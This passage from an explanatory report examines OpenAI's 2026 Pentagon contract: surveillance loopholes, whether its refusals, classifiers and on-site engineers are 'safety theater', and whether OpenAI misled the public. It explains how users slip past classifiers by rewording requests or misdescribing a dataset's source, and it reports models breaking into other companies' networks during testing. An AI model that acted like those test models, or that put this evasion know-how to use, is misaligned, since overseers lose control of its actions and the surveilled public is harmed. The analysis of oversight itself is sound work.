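The memo predates these changes, but the second sentence addresses Amodei's main worry by naming purchased data. It is surprising that the Pentagon accepted this so soon after it broke with Anthropic over the same subject. But Anthropic's phrase was about the "analysis" of bulk data, and the amendment does not use that word. It bans tracking, surveillance and monitoring, including when the Pentagon does them with bought data, so it matters a lot whether analysing a database counts as one of the three.

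Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army and under secretary of defence, wrote a post in the role of an "evil" Pentagon general counsel to show how such a lawyer might argue that the contract doesn't rule out the uses Amodei feared. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the post.

The lawyer starts with "surveillance". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, gives the word a technical meaning. In Carson's summary, it means using a device to acquire the contents of communications to or from a person in the United States. The amendment mentions FISA by name, so the lawyer argues that the word must have its FISA meaning there too. On this reading, an agency that buys location records has not intercepted anything. Running the records through a model is "only data analysis of lawfully acquired commercial information", which the ban doesn't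 cover.

"Tracking" is harder for the lawyer because, as far as Carson recalls, it isn't a technical term. The lawyer argues that tracking means following a particular person over time. If an analyst asks the model who went to the mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York, the lawyer says that this isn't tracking, because the question names nobody and is asked only once. He says it isn't "monitoring" either, since that also has to go on for a while. Finally, the contract says only that the department "understands" the limitation to prohibit these things, when it could have said that the limitation prohibits them, and the lawyer will claim that the weaker wording must mean something.

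If he is right, the Pentagon can run any one-time search that has no named target and intercepts no communications. The Tulsa search would produce a list of Americans picked out by their religion and travel, which is close to what Amodei had described.

The reference to purchased data is a problem for the lawyer's argument. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, and if handling bought data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the parties had no reason to mention it. He can answer that the reference still has some effect, because it stops the Pentagon from using bought data to follow a named American for months. That answer works for a one-off search but is weaker for repeated ones, because an analyst who ran the Tulsa query every morning would have trouble denying that he was monitoring somebody.

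The government has read words this way before. A director of national intelligence once denied under oath that the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. His answer was false by the ordinary meaning of the question, but as Astral Codex Ten explains, the government used "collecting" to mean searching its databases and had other words for adding data to them.

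Jessica Tillipman, who runs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, found other weak points in the wording. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product. For example, an analyst might ask a model to map a foreign smuggling network from phone data and, without having set out to watch any Americans, receive profiles of fifty who had been near its members. Without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products, she writes, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She also reads the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", as tying the ban to authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

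### Why the new wording is still a gain

Carson thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. He wrote that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans through commercial databases "without recourse", and that language models will make this far more powerful. A contract that bans any of it goes further than the law, whereas the original contract had added almost nothing to existing law. Carson answered "Maybe" when asked whether the government would read the words as his evil lawyer did.

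Zvi Mowshowitz makes two more points in favour of the new wording. It puts the parties' intentions on record, which would count in a dispute even if the definitions are loose. It also gives OpenAI a basis for building technical safeguards around its own reading of the ban, so the model may refuse a request even if a lawyer finds a way around the contract.

The wording is probably most effective with people who aren't looking for ways around it, including most government lawyers. An ordinary officer who read that sentence would likely conclude that he shouldn't feed Americans' phone records to the model. It offers much less protection against a department that badly wants the data, and Amodei had just spent months negotiating with a department that seemed to want it.

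Enforcing the contract is a bigger problem than its wording. The Pentagon decides at the time whether a use is lawful, and OpenAI may not learn of the use. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier who disagrees usually has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, normally money. These AI deals may instead be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules and contain only the dispute procedures the parties negotiated. OpenAI hasn't said which kind it signed.

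OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but by then the surveillance would already have happened. Ending the contract might also be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

### Rules written since

The government has since moved to standardise the kind of contract that Anthropic refused. By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a clause that would extend "any lawful" use to them. According to Tillipman, the clause would also forbid AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's own policies.

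Trump's June order goes further for national security work. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. On surveillance, the order bars only what is "unauthorized or unlawful", so lawful purchases of data are still allowed. A company that wanted Anthropic's two red lines in a new contract would now be asking officials to work around a presidential order as well as Hegseth's January instruction.

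Congress could settle the weapons question by turning the Pentagon's policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

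If this passed, Hegseth could no longer drop the review process by himself, but it would not enact Anthropic's red line. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate language would get through the full Congress.

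The Senate draft does less about surveillance. Several Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, had introduced bills on military AI in the preceding weeks. The committee mostly followed a different bill, from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the others.

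## Were OpenAI's technical safeguards mostly "safety theater"?

Amodei was probably right that OpenAI's safeguards could not do most of what the company promised on surveillance. His argument about weapons is weaker, and the percentages he gave were a guess. The safeguards mattered a lot because the contract left so much open. If the law allowed a use that crossed OpenAI's red lines, little besides the company's "safety stack" could prevent it.

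Amodei estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, though he allowed that they "don't have zero efficacy", The Decoder reports. He gave no measurement to support the estimate, and it isn't clear what the percentages refer to. He might have meant that the safeguards would stop a fifth of attempted abuses, or just that they were mostly for show. According to The American Bazaar, he told reporters after the leak that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", which is another reason not to rely on the number.

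The safeguards were also still a plan when Amodei wrote the memo, and he was judging them by his company's experience with similar measures. On 4 March, five days after the deal, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". According to The Decoder, a three-month implementation period was meant for settling open questions, including how the technical mechanisms would work.

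### What the safety layer consists of

OpenAI's plan had four parts: refusals, classifiers, engineers on site and a restriction to cloud servers.

The company trains the model to refuse certain kinds of request by rewarding it for declining them until it does so reliably in tests. This training works best against blunt requests. If an officer asked a model to rank the residents of Ohio by their loyalty to the president, the model would quite likely decline. The training works much less well when a harmful task looks like ordinary office work.

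Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and can block a request or flag it for human review later. OpenAI says it will run the classifiers itself and keep updating them. This is an advantage because the company can respond to new kinds of abuse without retraining the model. But a classifier that processes only the text of a conversation has no more information about the outside world than the model does.

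OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, with its safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers from a freedom-of-information lawsuit that confirm the part about engineers. A document dated 27 February lets OpenAI send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations around the world. An engineer there can learn things that a program can't determine from a prompt, such as what an office does and why it wants a dataset.

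However, the clause describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system, which is different from inspecting it. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* adds that an engineer who noticed something wrong would have to blow the whistle on a classified programme, risking their career and possibly legal liability.

There are also far too many prompts for people to read. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the department's boast that 1.3 million of its employees had written "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Most of these were presumably routine, and they went to various companies' models. But if the total was 30 million, employees wrote about 200,000 a day. Someone who spent one minute on each prompt would read 480 in a working day, so a team of twenty would read under 5% of them.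 Amodei had made the same complaint about Anthropic's own engineers.

The fourth part, cloud-only deployment, means the model runs in data centres and never on a drone or other device in the field (the "edge"). OpenAI argued that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board.

That is true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but not of a system in which a model in a data centre picks the targets and sends the coordinates to the weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making, though they also make a system easier to control or cut off. Anthropic reportedly thought the restriction changed nothing, since any such use of its models would have run in the cloud anyway.

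Understanding AI is less worried about weapons in the short term. Today's frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, need too much computing power to fit comfortably in a drone, and nobody has optimised them for aiming in real time. This makes a disaster less likely, but it also makes OpenAI's promise less meaningful, because agreeing not to put a model on a drone restricts the Pentagon very little if the model won't fit there anyway.

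### What a model cannot see

Amodei's main objection would apply even to a much better model than today's, because whether a task crosses a red line often depends on facts that aren't in the conversation.

If someone asks a model to rank forty sites by how likely each is to hide a missile launcher, the request looks the same whether the ranking will go to an officer who spends an hour checking it or to a program that sends drones to the top five. The model can't see what happens to its answer. Similarly, a list of names and phone numbers doesn't always reveal whether the people on it are American or how the government got it. The model can request more information, but it has to rely on the answer, and Amodei pointed out that a user can get past a refusal just by misdescribing the data.

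The problem is easiest to see with location records. Suppose the Navy wants to plan bus routes in Norfolk, Virginia, and 5,000 of its employees agree to share their phone locations for a month. An analyst gives the model a file that starts like this:

| Phone | Time | Latitude | Longitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0417 | 06:10 | 36.887 | -76.259 |
| 0417 | 06:55 | 36.946 | -76.303 |
| 0982 | 06:20 | 36.852 | -76.286 |

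He asks where each phone spends the night and where it goes in the morning. Suppose instead that nobody agreed to anything, and an intelligence office bought the same rows from a data broker. Its analyst asks the same question to learn people's home addresses and daily habits.

A filter bases its decision only on its input, which here is the file plus the question. The Navy and the intelligence office submit the same input, so the filter must either allow both requests or refuse both. Even a filter that sometimes decided at random would be equally likely to refuse either one. More training wouldn't help, because the fact that separates the two cases isn't in the input.

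Real files are rarely that clean. A broker's file might contain advertising identifiers or the broker's name, and a good model could detect them and refuse. That would catch a careless analyst, but probably not one with a reason to hide the data's source.

A safeguard could still prevent the surveillance in this example. OpenAI could have its model refuse every request to analyse bulk location data about people in the United States, which would stop the intelligence office. But that would also stop the bus planners and a good deal of lawful intelligence work in which Americans and foreigners appear in the same dataset. A filter that reads only the input can't block the surveillance without also blocking these lawful uses. "Theater" is a fair word for a safeguard if its developer claims it can tell these cases apart, but it is too harsh for one that simply refuses them all.

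### Adding information from outside the prompt

A filter can work better with more context. OpenAI could tie each account to a particular office and purpose, and let the bus planners load only files that come with a record of consent. The filter could then use both the input and its source to allow the volunteers' rows and refuse the purchased ones.

Logs would help with a different weakness. Understanding AI points out that a mass surveillance programme would naturally divide its work among many copies of a model, and the work given to any one copy might not reveal the programme's purpose. One copy might match phones to addresses while another summarised a person's activities over a week, and each task would look routine by itself. Someone who could read all the copies' logs together would have a much better chance of seeing the pattern, and an engineer who knew the office could say whether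 it had a legitimate reason to do this work.

But the Pentagon would supply most of this information. If a Pentagon employee marks data as "collected with consent", OpenAI is still taking the customer's word for it. OpenAI claims that its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. To do that for purchased data, it would need to see the logs on a classified network and find out how the department acquired its datasets. In its public description, OpenAI mentions running and updating classifiers, but not access to those logs or to information about how the data was acquired.

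Weapons are a somewhat easier case. Someone has to connect a model in the cloud to a drone before the model can direct it, and a company that runs the deployment has a decent chance of noticing or forbidding the connection. The company would find it harder to notice a person copying a list of coordinates from one screen to another without checking them, which would technically keep a human in the loop but add little oversight.

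### How reliable are refusals and classifiers?

Safeguards also fail when the input contains all the necessary information. In his guide for The New York Times, Metz wrote that technical guardrails could not prevent the use of AI for mass surveillance. He said today's guardrails do not always work as designed, and that AI could aid surveillance in many ways even when they do.

Classifiers also block harmless requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's 2026 models, complains that the company's refusals and classifiers have flagged a lot of them. This is one user's opinion, but setting any classifier to catch more abuse means blocking more honest work, and a military customer in the middle of a war will want it set loosely.

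A user who keeps trying is more likely to get past a classifier. If a classifier catches 90% of forbidden requests and a user rewords one of them ten times, the chance of blocking all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming the attempts are independent. At least one would get through about two times in three. Real attempts aren't independent, and a string of blocked requests ought to alert somebody long before the tenth. Flagging requests may therefore be more useful than blocking them, provided that whoever reads the flags is free to act on them.

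In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing, according to The Intercept. These incidents suggest that a developer can fail to contain a model even in its own tests, though they don't show how often a model's refusals would fail in military work.

False information would make such a failure more likely. Suppose a tester tells a model, deliberately or by mistake, that a real network is a simulation. An attack that would be harmless in a simulation then does real damage, and the model may have no way to tell that the network is real.

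Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such incidents made her doubt whether the companies were fit to help the Pentagon build guardrails. She wanted independent risk assessments instead of the companies' own.

### Anthropic used the same kinds of safeguard

Anthropic had relied on much the same measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on public and private sources, reports that Claude Gov came with trained refusals, external classifiers that could block requests or flag them for later, and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. He adds that nobody had accused Claude Gov of refusing a request it should have accepted. That may be because Anthropic had tuned it well or because it rarely refused anything.

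If these methods are 80% theater, a lot of Anthropic's own work for the military was theater too. That is awkward for Amodei, but he didn't contradict himself. He acknowledged that the methods did some good, and Anthropic used them in addition to a contract that banned both uses outright, while OpenAI relied on them to make up for a contract without outright bans. Anthropic's experience with the methods also gave Amodei better grounds for judging them than most critics had.

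It is unclear how much Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. The federal court in California found that the company had no direct view of it, which is hard to reconcile with its engineers being able to monitor queries. One possible explanation is that the engineers saw only the projects they worked on, while much of Claude's use went through Palantir's software without their involvement.

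An episode from the Iran war suggests that Anthropic's own safeguards gave it little oversight of how the military used Claude. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

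### Palantir's offer

The memo's harshest passage on safeguards concerned the classifier that Palantir had offered to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wrote that Palantir thought unhappy employees needed something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them". In his telling, Palantir was selling a way to keep staff calm, regardless of whether the classifier stopped any abuse.

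This is one side's account of a sales pitch. In principle, Palantir was better placed than either AI company to build a useful filter, because the military used Claude inside Palantir's software and Palantir may have known more about where the data came from and who was asking. But as a defence contractor, it had little to gain from obstructing its biggest customers.

Palantir's classifier may well have been theater, but Palantir's offer is poor evidence about OpenAI, which was planning to run its own classifier. The Decoder reports that, according to a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans, the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon projects.

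### Would the Pentagon accept a refusal?

OpenAI's best argument is that its red lines are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements because it would run the safeguards itself. A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon, who had worked through the question with Claude and ChatGPT, suggested why this might be true. A company that runs its own safeguards can stop a request as it happens, while a company with only a contract can sue, perhaps years later. This is a good point, because even a strict clause against surveillance can't stop an analyst on the day he uploads the phone records, but a refusal might.

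The same commenter noted a conflict of interest, since the company doing the monitoring gets paid only while the contract continues. The commenter proposed an independent body with the legal authority to audit classified AI systems, like the regulators of nuclear power and aviation.

OpenAI's argument also depends on the company being allowed to refuse lawful requests. According to Mowshowitz, both sides in Anthropic's talks fought over wording because they believed that a clause permitting "all lawful use" would make it illegal to build a safety layer that deliberately refused such requests. He warns that this belief may be mistaken. If it is correct, the safety layer can be no stricter than the contract, so it can't block the use of purchased data that a gap in the contract allows. OpenAI, however, expected to build whatever safeguards it liked and the Pentagon to respect the refusals.

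The Pentagon had at least wanted few technical safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it.

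The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that. The lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers were marked as drafts. OpenAI's denial is specific enough that it may well be true. Even a rejected draft shows what the Pentagon was asking for three weeks before the deal. The Pentagon had good reason to ask, because a soldier could be in real danger if software refused to answer during an operation.

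Congress has learned little about what the two sides agreed to. Warren complained in July that the department had disclosed nothing about its classified AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth what safeguards the contracts contained and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February contract document before releasing it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's engineers have the power to inspect what the military does with the model or whether all such checks are left to the Pentagon.

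## Did OpenAI and Altman tell "straight up lies" about the deal?

OpenAI said several things about the deal that were false or misleading. But there is no good public evidence that Altman or his colleagues knew they were false at the time, so "lies" is too strong for most of them. The closest to a lie was Altman's statement, on the night of the deal, that OpenAI had put its red lines into the agreement.

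To lie, you have to say something you believe is false. An honest mistake isn't a lie, and neither is a misleading statement that is literally true, such as a landlord telling you the flat hasn't leaked since he bought it when he bought it last week. Amodei does seem to have meant that OpenAI lied in this strict sense. He called its messaging "mendacious", and in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he contrasted Anthropic's conduct with "colluding with them to produce 'safety theater' for the benefit of employees", which could only be deliberate.

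### Whom did Amodei accuse?

Most outlets printed only the words "straight up lies". Invezz's *Anthropic resumes Pentagon talks in last ditch attempt to reach deal* (2026) quotes more of the sentence, reporting that Amodei described statements from both the Pentagon and OpenAI as "just straight up lies about these issues or tries to confuse them". The quotation is grammatical only if "lies" is a verb, like "tries", so the subject was presumably something like "messaging". If so, Amodei was accusing both organisations, and he allowed that some of what they put out was merely confusing.

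Most reports left the Pentagon out of the "straight up lies" accusation. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* applied the phrase to Altman in the headline and to OpenAI's messaging in the article. The memo does criticize Altman by name, but it accuses him of falsely presenting himself as a peacemaker.

It's unclear from the published excerpts which "issues" Amodei meant. If he wrote the memo on Friday 27 February, he was reacting to Altman's first statements and to whatever officials were saying, not to OpenAI's long public defence of the contract. That defence, which contains OpenAI's most specific claims, came out on Saturday.

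By then the Pentagon had made claims he could object to. On Thursday, according to Mowshowitz's timeline, Emil Michael said that using AI for mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. That is true of some kinds of surveillance but not of analysing data the government has bought. On Saturday Michael added that the department didn't spy on Americans' domestic communications, even "via commercial collection", and that doing so would be unlawful. Five years earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency was buying Americans' phone locations and thought it needed no warrant. A location record isn't a communication, so Michael's statement may be literally true, but most people would take it to mean that the Pentagon doesn't buy data about them.

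### The same red lines as Anthropic

Altman first claimed to share Anthropic's red lines in his Thursday memo to staff, which Axios obtained. OpenAI repeated the claim over the next two days, in slightly different words each time.

| When and where | Surveillance | Weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 February, Altman's memo to staff | No AI for mass surveillance | No AI for autonomous lethal weapons |
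| 27 February, Altman's post on X | "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" | "human responsibility for the use of force" |
| 28 February, OpenAI's web page | No use of its technology for "mass domestic surveillance" | No use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" |
| The contract as signed | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No power to "independently direct" such weapons where a rule requires human control |

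The wording Altman used on Friday about weapons is weaker than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for a drone even if it picks its own targets. Bloomberg Government noted that the wording stayed close to existing Pentagon policy, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

In the version of his post that Techyes reproduces, Altman also wrote of the two principles that the department "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement". The second half is misleading, because the agreement contained conditional versions of the principles, and the conditions depended on the government's own rules. The first half at least hinted at this, because it implied that the principles were already in those rules.

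On Saturday OpenAI made a more definite claim, writing that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that its exclusion from lawful use "was made explicit in our contract". The two paragraphs printed on the same web page never mention mass domestic surveillance. On Monday the company announced new language that it said "makes explicit that our tools will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance". It would have had little reason to add this if the contract had already been explicit. Judging by the published text, Saturday's claim was false, though OpenAI may have thought that "unconstrained monitoring" covered mass domestic surveillance.

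Altman may not have known that OpenAI's red lines differed from Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI's messaging, thinks OpenAI regarded anything that crossed its red lines as already illegal. Someone who believed that could accept "all lawful purposes" and sincerely claim to have the same limits as Anthropic. Mowshowitz headed one part of his account "Altman Does Not Present As Understanding The Difference In Redlines".

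But Amodei had published his reasons on Thursday, before Altman signed, including the argument about purchased data. OpenAI's Saturday page has a section responding to his statement, but it doesn't mention purchased data. Whoever wrote it either missed Amodei's main point or chose to leave it out.

Altman's later remarks don't clear this up. At a staff meeting on Tuesday 3 March, he told employees that they might like one military operation and dislike another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. This is compatible with the red lines, since neither covers the choice of which country to strike. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Altman also said OpenAI shouldn't decide what the law allows, yet would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the Pentagon thought, and Mowshowitz couldn't reconcile the two. If OpenAI's red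 lines are the same as the law and the Pentagon interprets the law, the Pentagon also decides where the red lines are.

### More guardrails than any earlier deal

On Saturday OpenAI wrote, "We think our agreement has more guardrails than any previous agreement", and said this included Anthropic's. It listed its control of the safety stack, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and the contract terms.

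OpenAI's claim to have the stronger agreement was wrong about what the contracts prohibited. Anthropic's existing agreement barred both red-line uses outright and had no "all lawful use" clause. Mowshowitz concludes that the claim is "not true of the existing contract language we have seen so far."

OpenAI has a better case on technical safeguards. Anthropic already used the same kinds, but nobody outside Anthropic and the Pentagon knows whether its contract guaranteed them or the Pentagon just allowed them. If only OpenAI got those rights in writing, it could fairly say its contract had more guardrails of that kind.

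On the same web page, OpenAI also claimed that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name Anthropic, but Anthropic was the only company whose model was already running on classified networks, so readers would naturally have thought of it. "Removed" was unfair, but "reduced" was probably fair because Anthropic had loosened its rules for government customers.

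OpenAI told the public that its deal was better than Anthropic's without having read Anthropic's contract. That contract was confidential, and OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with a competitor, so the two companies never compared terms. Some OpenAI staff seem to have been honestly mistaken about Anthropic's deal, which makes a lie less likely. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee who said publicly that OpenAI's deal wasn't worth it, had thought Anthropic was supplying a model without safeguards until Sam McAllister of Anthropic corrected him.

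### Current law, fixed in place

OpenAI claimed on Saturday that the contract locked in current law and policy. Based on the published wording, that was false for surveillance and very doubtful for weapons. Mowshowitz, who collected lawyers' reactions, reports that almost all of them thought OpenAI was mistaken.

OpenAI's claim looks more like bad legal analysis than a lie. OpenAI printed the clauses on the same page as the claim, and outside lawyers were finding faults in them within a day or so. If OpenAI had known the claim was false, it would have done better to withhold the text. But most people who read a page like that will read the reassuring answer and skip the contract.

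### No work for the NSA

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that the deal excluded the National Security Agency. Many people doubted her, and the published text gave them reason to. It allowed "the Department of War" to use the system, the NSA is part of that department, and the contract had a paragraph about intelligence activities. That paragraph doesn't prove her wrong, because other parts of the military also do intelligence work. An unpublished clause or the way OpenAI planned to deliver the system might also have kept the NSA out.

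On Monday OpenAI announced that the department had "affirmed" the exclusion, so the claim was probably true from then on, at least as a promise. It is unclear whether the claim was true before then. The word "affirmed" suggests the Pentagon was confirming something both sides already understood, but OpenAI would have had good reason to choose that word even if the exclusion was new.

### The same terms for Anthropic

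In the memo, Amodei denies that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the terms OpenAI got. OpenAI was more careful in its own account, writing that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, that it didn't know why Anthropic "could not reach this deal", and that it hoped Anthropic would consider it.

According to Mowshowitz, Jeremy Lewin, a Trump administration official, confirmed that OpenAI had accepted language that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. Mowshowitz believes the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the key terms, but he also writes that the two deals were not identical. Amodei complained that Anthropic had asked for some of the other things OpenAI received and been turned down.

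Both accounts can be right, because the Pentagon could have offered Anthropic the same "all lawful purposes" wording while refusing it some of the guarantees about safeguards and engineers that it later gave OpenAI. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails between Amodei and Michael, released in the court case, show the two were fighting about guardrails, not access. That fits Amodei's account, though it doesn't establish which guarantees he asked for.

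So anyone who said that Anthropic had turned down the same deal was at best half right. OpenAI's statement was accurate as far as anyone can tell, although "could not reach this deal" implied that Anthropic had wanted the deal and failed to get it. By Monday the comparison was even weaker, because OpenAI's amended contract mentioned purchased data, on which the Pentagon had refused to compromise with Anthropic.

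### What OpenAI conceded

Altman admitted that the hurried agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In Mowshowitz's account, he also conceded that a few days had not been enough time and that OpenAI had made mistakes, and he called the experience a lesson for higher-stakes decisions.

"Looked" describes only appearances, and a company can rush a contract without saying anything false about it. But the haste makes an honest mistake more plausible. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI didn't fully understand what it had signed. Haste doesn't explain why the company sounded so sure, though. It could have told the public that it had a rough deal, trusted the Pentagon and was still working out the details, which seems to have been close to the truth.

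OpenAI policy lead Connie LaRossa made the most damaging admission on Wednesday 4 March, when she said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". Four days earlier, OpenAI had answered "No" to two questions: whether the Pentagon could use its models for autonomous weapons, and whether it could use them for mass surveillance. In both answers, OpenAI wrote "We are confident that this cannot happen" and gave its safety stack as the first reason. If the terms of those safeguards were still open on Wednesday, OpenAI had no basis for that much confidence on Saturday.

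### How OpenAI answered the charge

Altman doesn't seem to have directly answered the accusation of lying. The closest he came was a veiled comment, reported by Fortune (2026), about what was "bad for society". On the day the memo came out, LaRossa said OpenAI was working to get the supply-chain designation lifted from Anthropic. The Decoder quotes her as saying that it "shouldn't be applied to a U.S. industry counterpart". That is a decent answer to the suggestion that OpenAI wanted Anthropic punished, but it doesn't address the claims about the contract. Some OpenAI employees were more annoyed at being called gullible, and T-shirts reading "member of gullible staff" were soon on sale.

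OpenAI's conduct that week is a better defence than anything it said about the memo, because people who are running a deception don't usually publish the evidence and then correct it. OpenAI published the main clauses within a day of the deal, and Altman took questions about them on X that Saturday evening. When critics found gaps in the clauses, the company went back to the Pentagon and got better wording by Monday.

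Before the leak, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had also argued on principle that contracts with private companies were the wrong place to set defence policy. He still thought Anthropic should be free to refuse a contract and that punishing it for refusing was unacceptable. If you agree with him, relying on existing law is a sensible way to hold a red line, and Altman's statement that the department "reflects" his principles in law describes a real safeguard.

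That defence works much better for Altman's beliefs than for OpenAI's wording. OpenAI could have believed that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and still told people that the current limits allow the government to analyse data it buys, but it didn't tell them. Establishing whether it kept quiet on purpose would take private records, such as the advice Altman got from his lawyers that Friday. If they had warned him that the contract allowed the analysis of purchased data, and he then posted that the ban on mass surveillance was in the agreement, Amodei's phrase "straight up lies" would be fair.

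## Why did OpenAI sign when Anthropic refused?

OpenAI probably signed because it wanted the classified work and trusted the Pentagon not to exploit the gaps in the contract. Its employees influenced the terms it asked for, but their influence doesn't explain why it wanted a deal.

In the memo, Amodei gave a different explanation, writing that "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". He probably meant that both companies would have worked with the Pentagon under some conditions, and that OpenAI only needed conditions good enough to satisfy its staff. He is less likely to have meant that OpenAI signed in order to placate employees, because hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just signed a letter backing Anthropic, and the obvious way to placate them was to refuse too.

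He also accused Altman of posing as a peacemaker while "undercutting our public support", which would make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. The memo said the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Amodei knew Altman better than most critics did, but he was also a competitor, and he was writing on one of the worst days in his company's history.

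### What OpenAI wanted

Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute. In his Thursday memo to staff, reported by Axios, he wrote that the fight had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that he hoped to "help de-escalate things". This was partly self-interest, because a government that could force Anthropic to hand over its models could do the same to OpenAI. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that the fight had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI lab. Altman said that if the deal led to peace, "we will look like geniuses", and that otherwise people would keep calling OpenAI rushed and careless.

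But Altman could have asked the Pentagon to back off without selling it anything. He answered that he had asked it to offer every AI company the same terms, which would give Anthropic a way back, though he didn't know whether Anthropic would want them. He hoped these terms would end the quarrel, but they included "all lawful purposes", the phrase that had started it. The Decoder's *The Pentagon OpenAI Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* quotes him as saying, "I don't know the details of what they received." He also said that Anthropic should have accepted if its offer was the same as OpenAI's.

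OpenAI was also interested in a deal before the crisis began. Contract papers that The Intercept obtained show that the company and the Pentagon were exchanging terms by 6 February, almost three weeks before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Sources told Axios that talks about classified work had sped up because of the fight with Anthropic. So Altman may well have wanted peace, but he was pursuing the contract anyway.

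His second reason was political. He wrote on X that he was surprised how many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and voters. He said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, though a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance would terrify him too. He added that he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

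If Altman believes this, it explains why he could accept "all lawful purposes" when Amodei couldn't. It doesn't explain as well why he signed that Friday, because elected officials can decide what the military may do without any particular company having to supply it. Altman himself thought Anthropic should be free to refuse without being labeled a risk.

Money is the simplest explanation. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders wrote that OpenAI had "swooped in" for contracts potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Within days, the State Department and other agencies had started switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Nobody has published evidence of how much this influenced Altman. But a company that sells AI to large organisations would normally want its main competitor's place on classified networks, and the Pentagon was offering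 it in a hurry.

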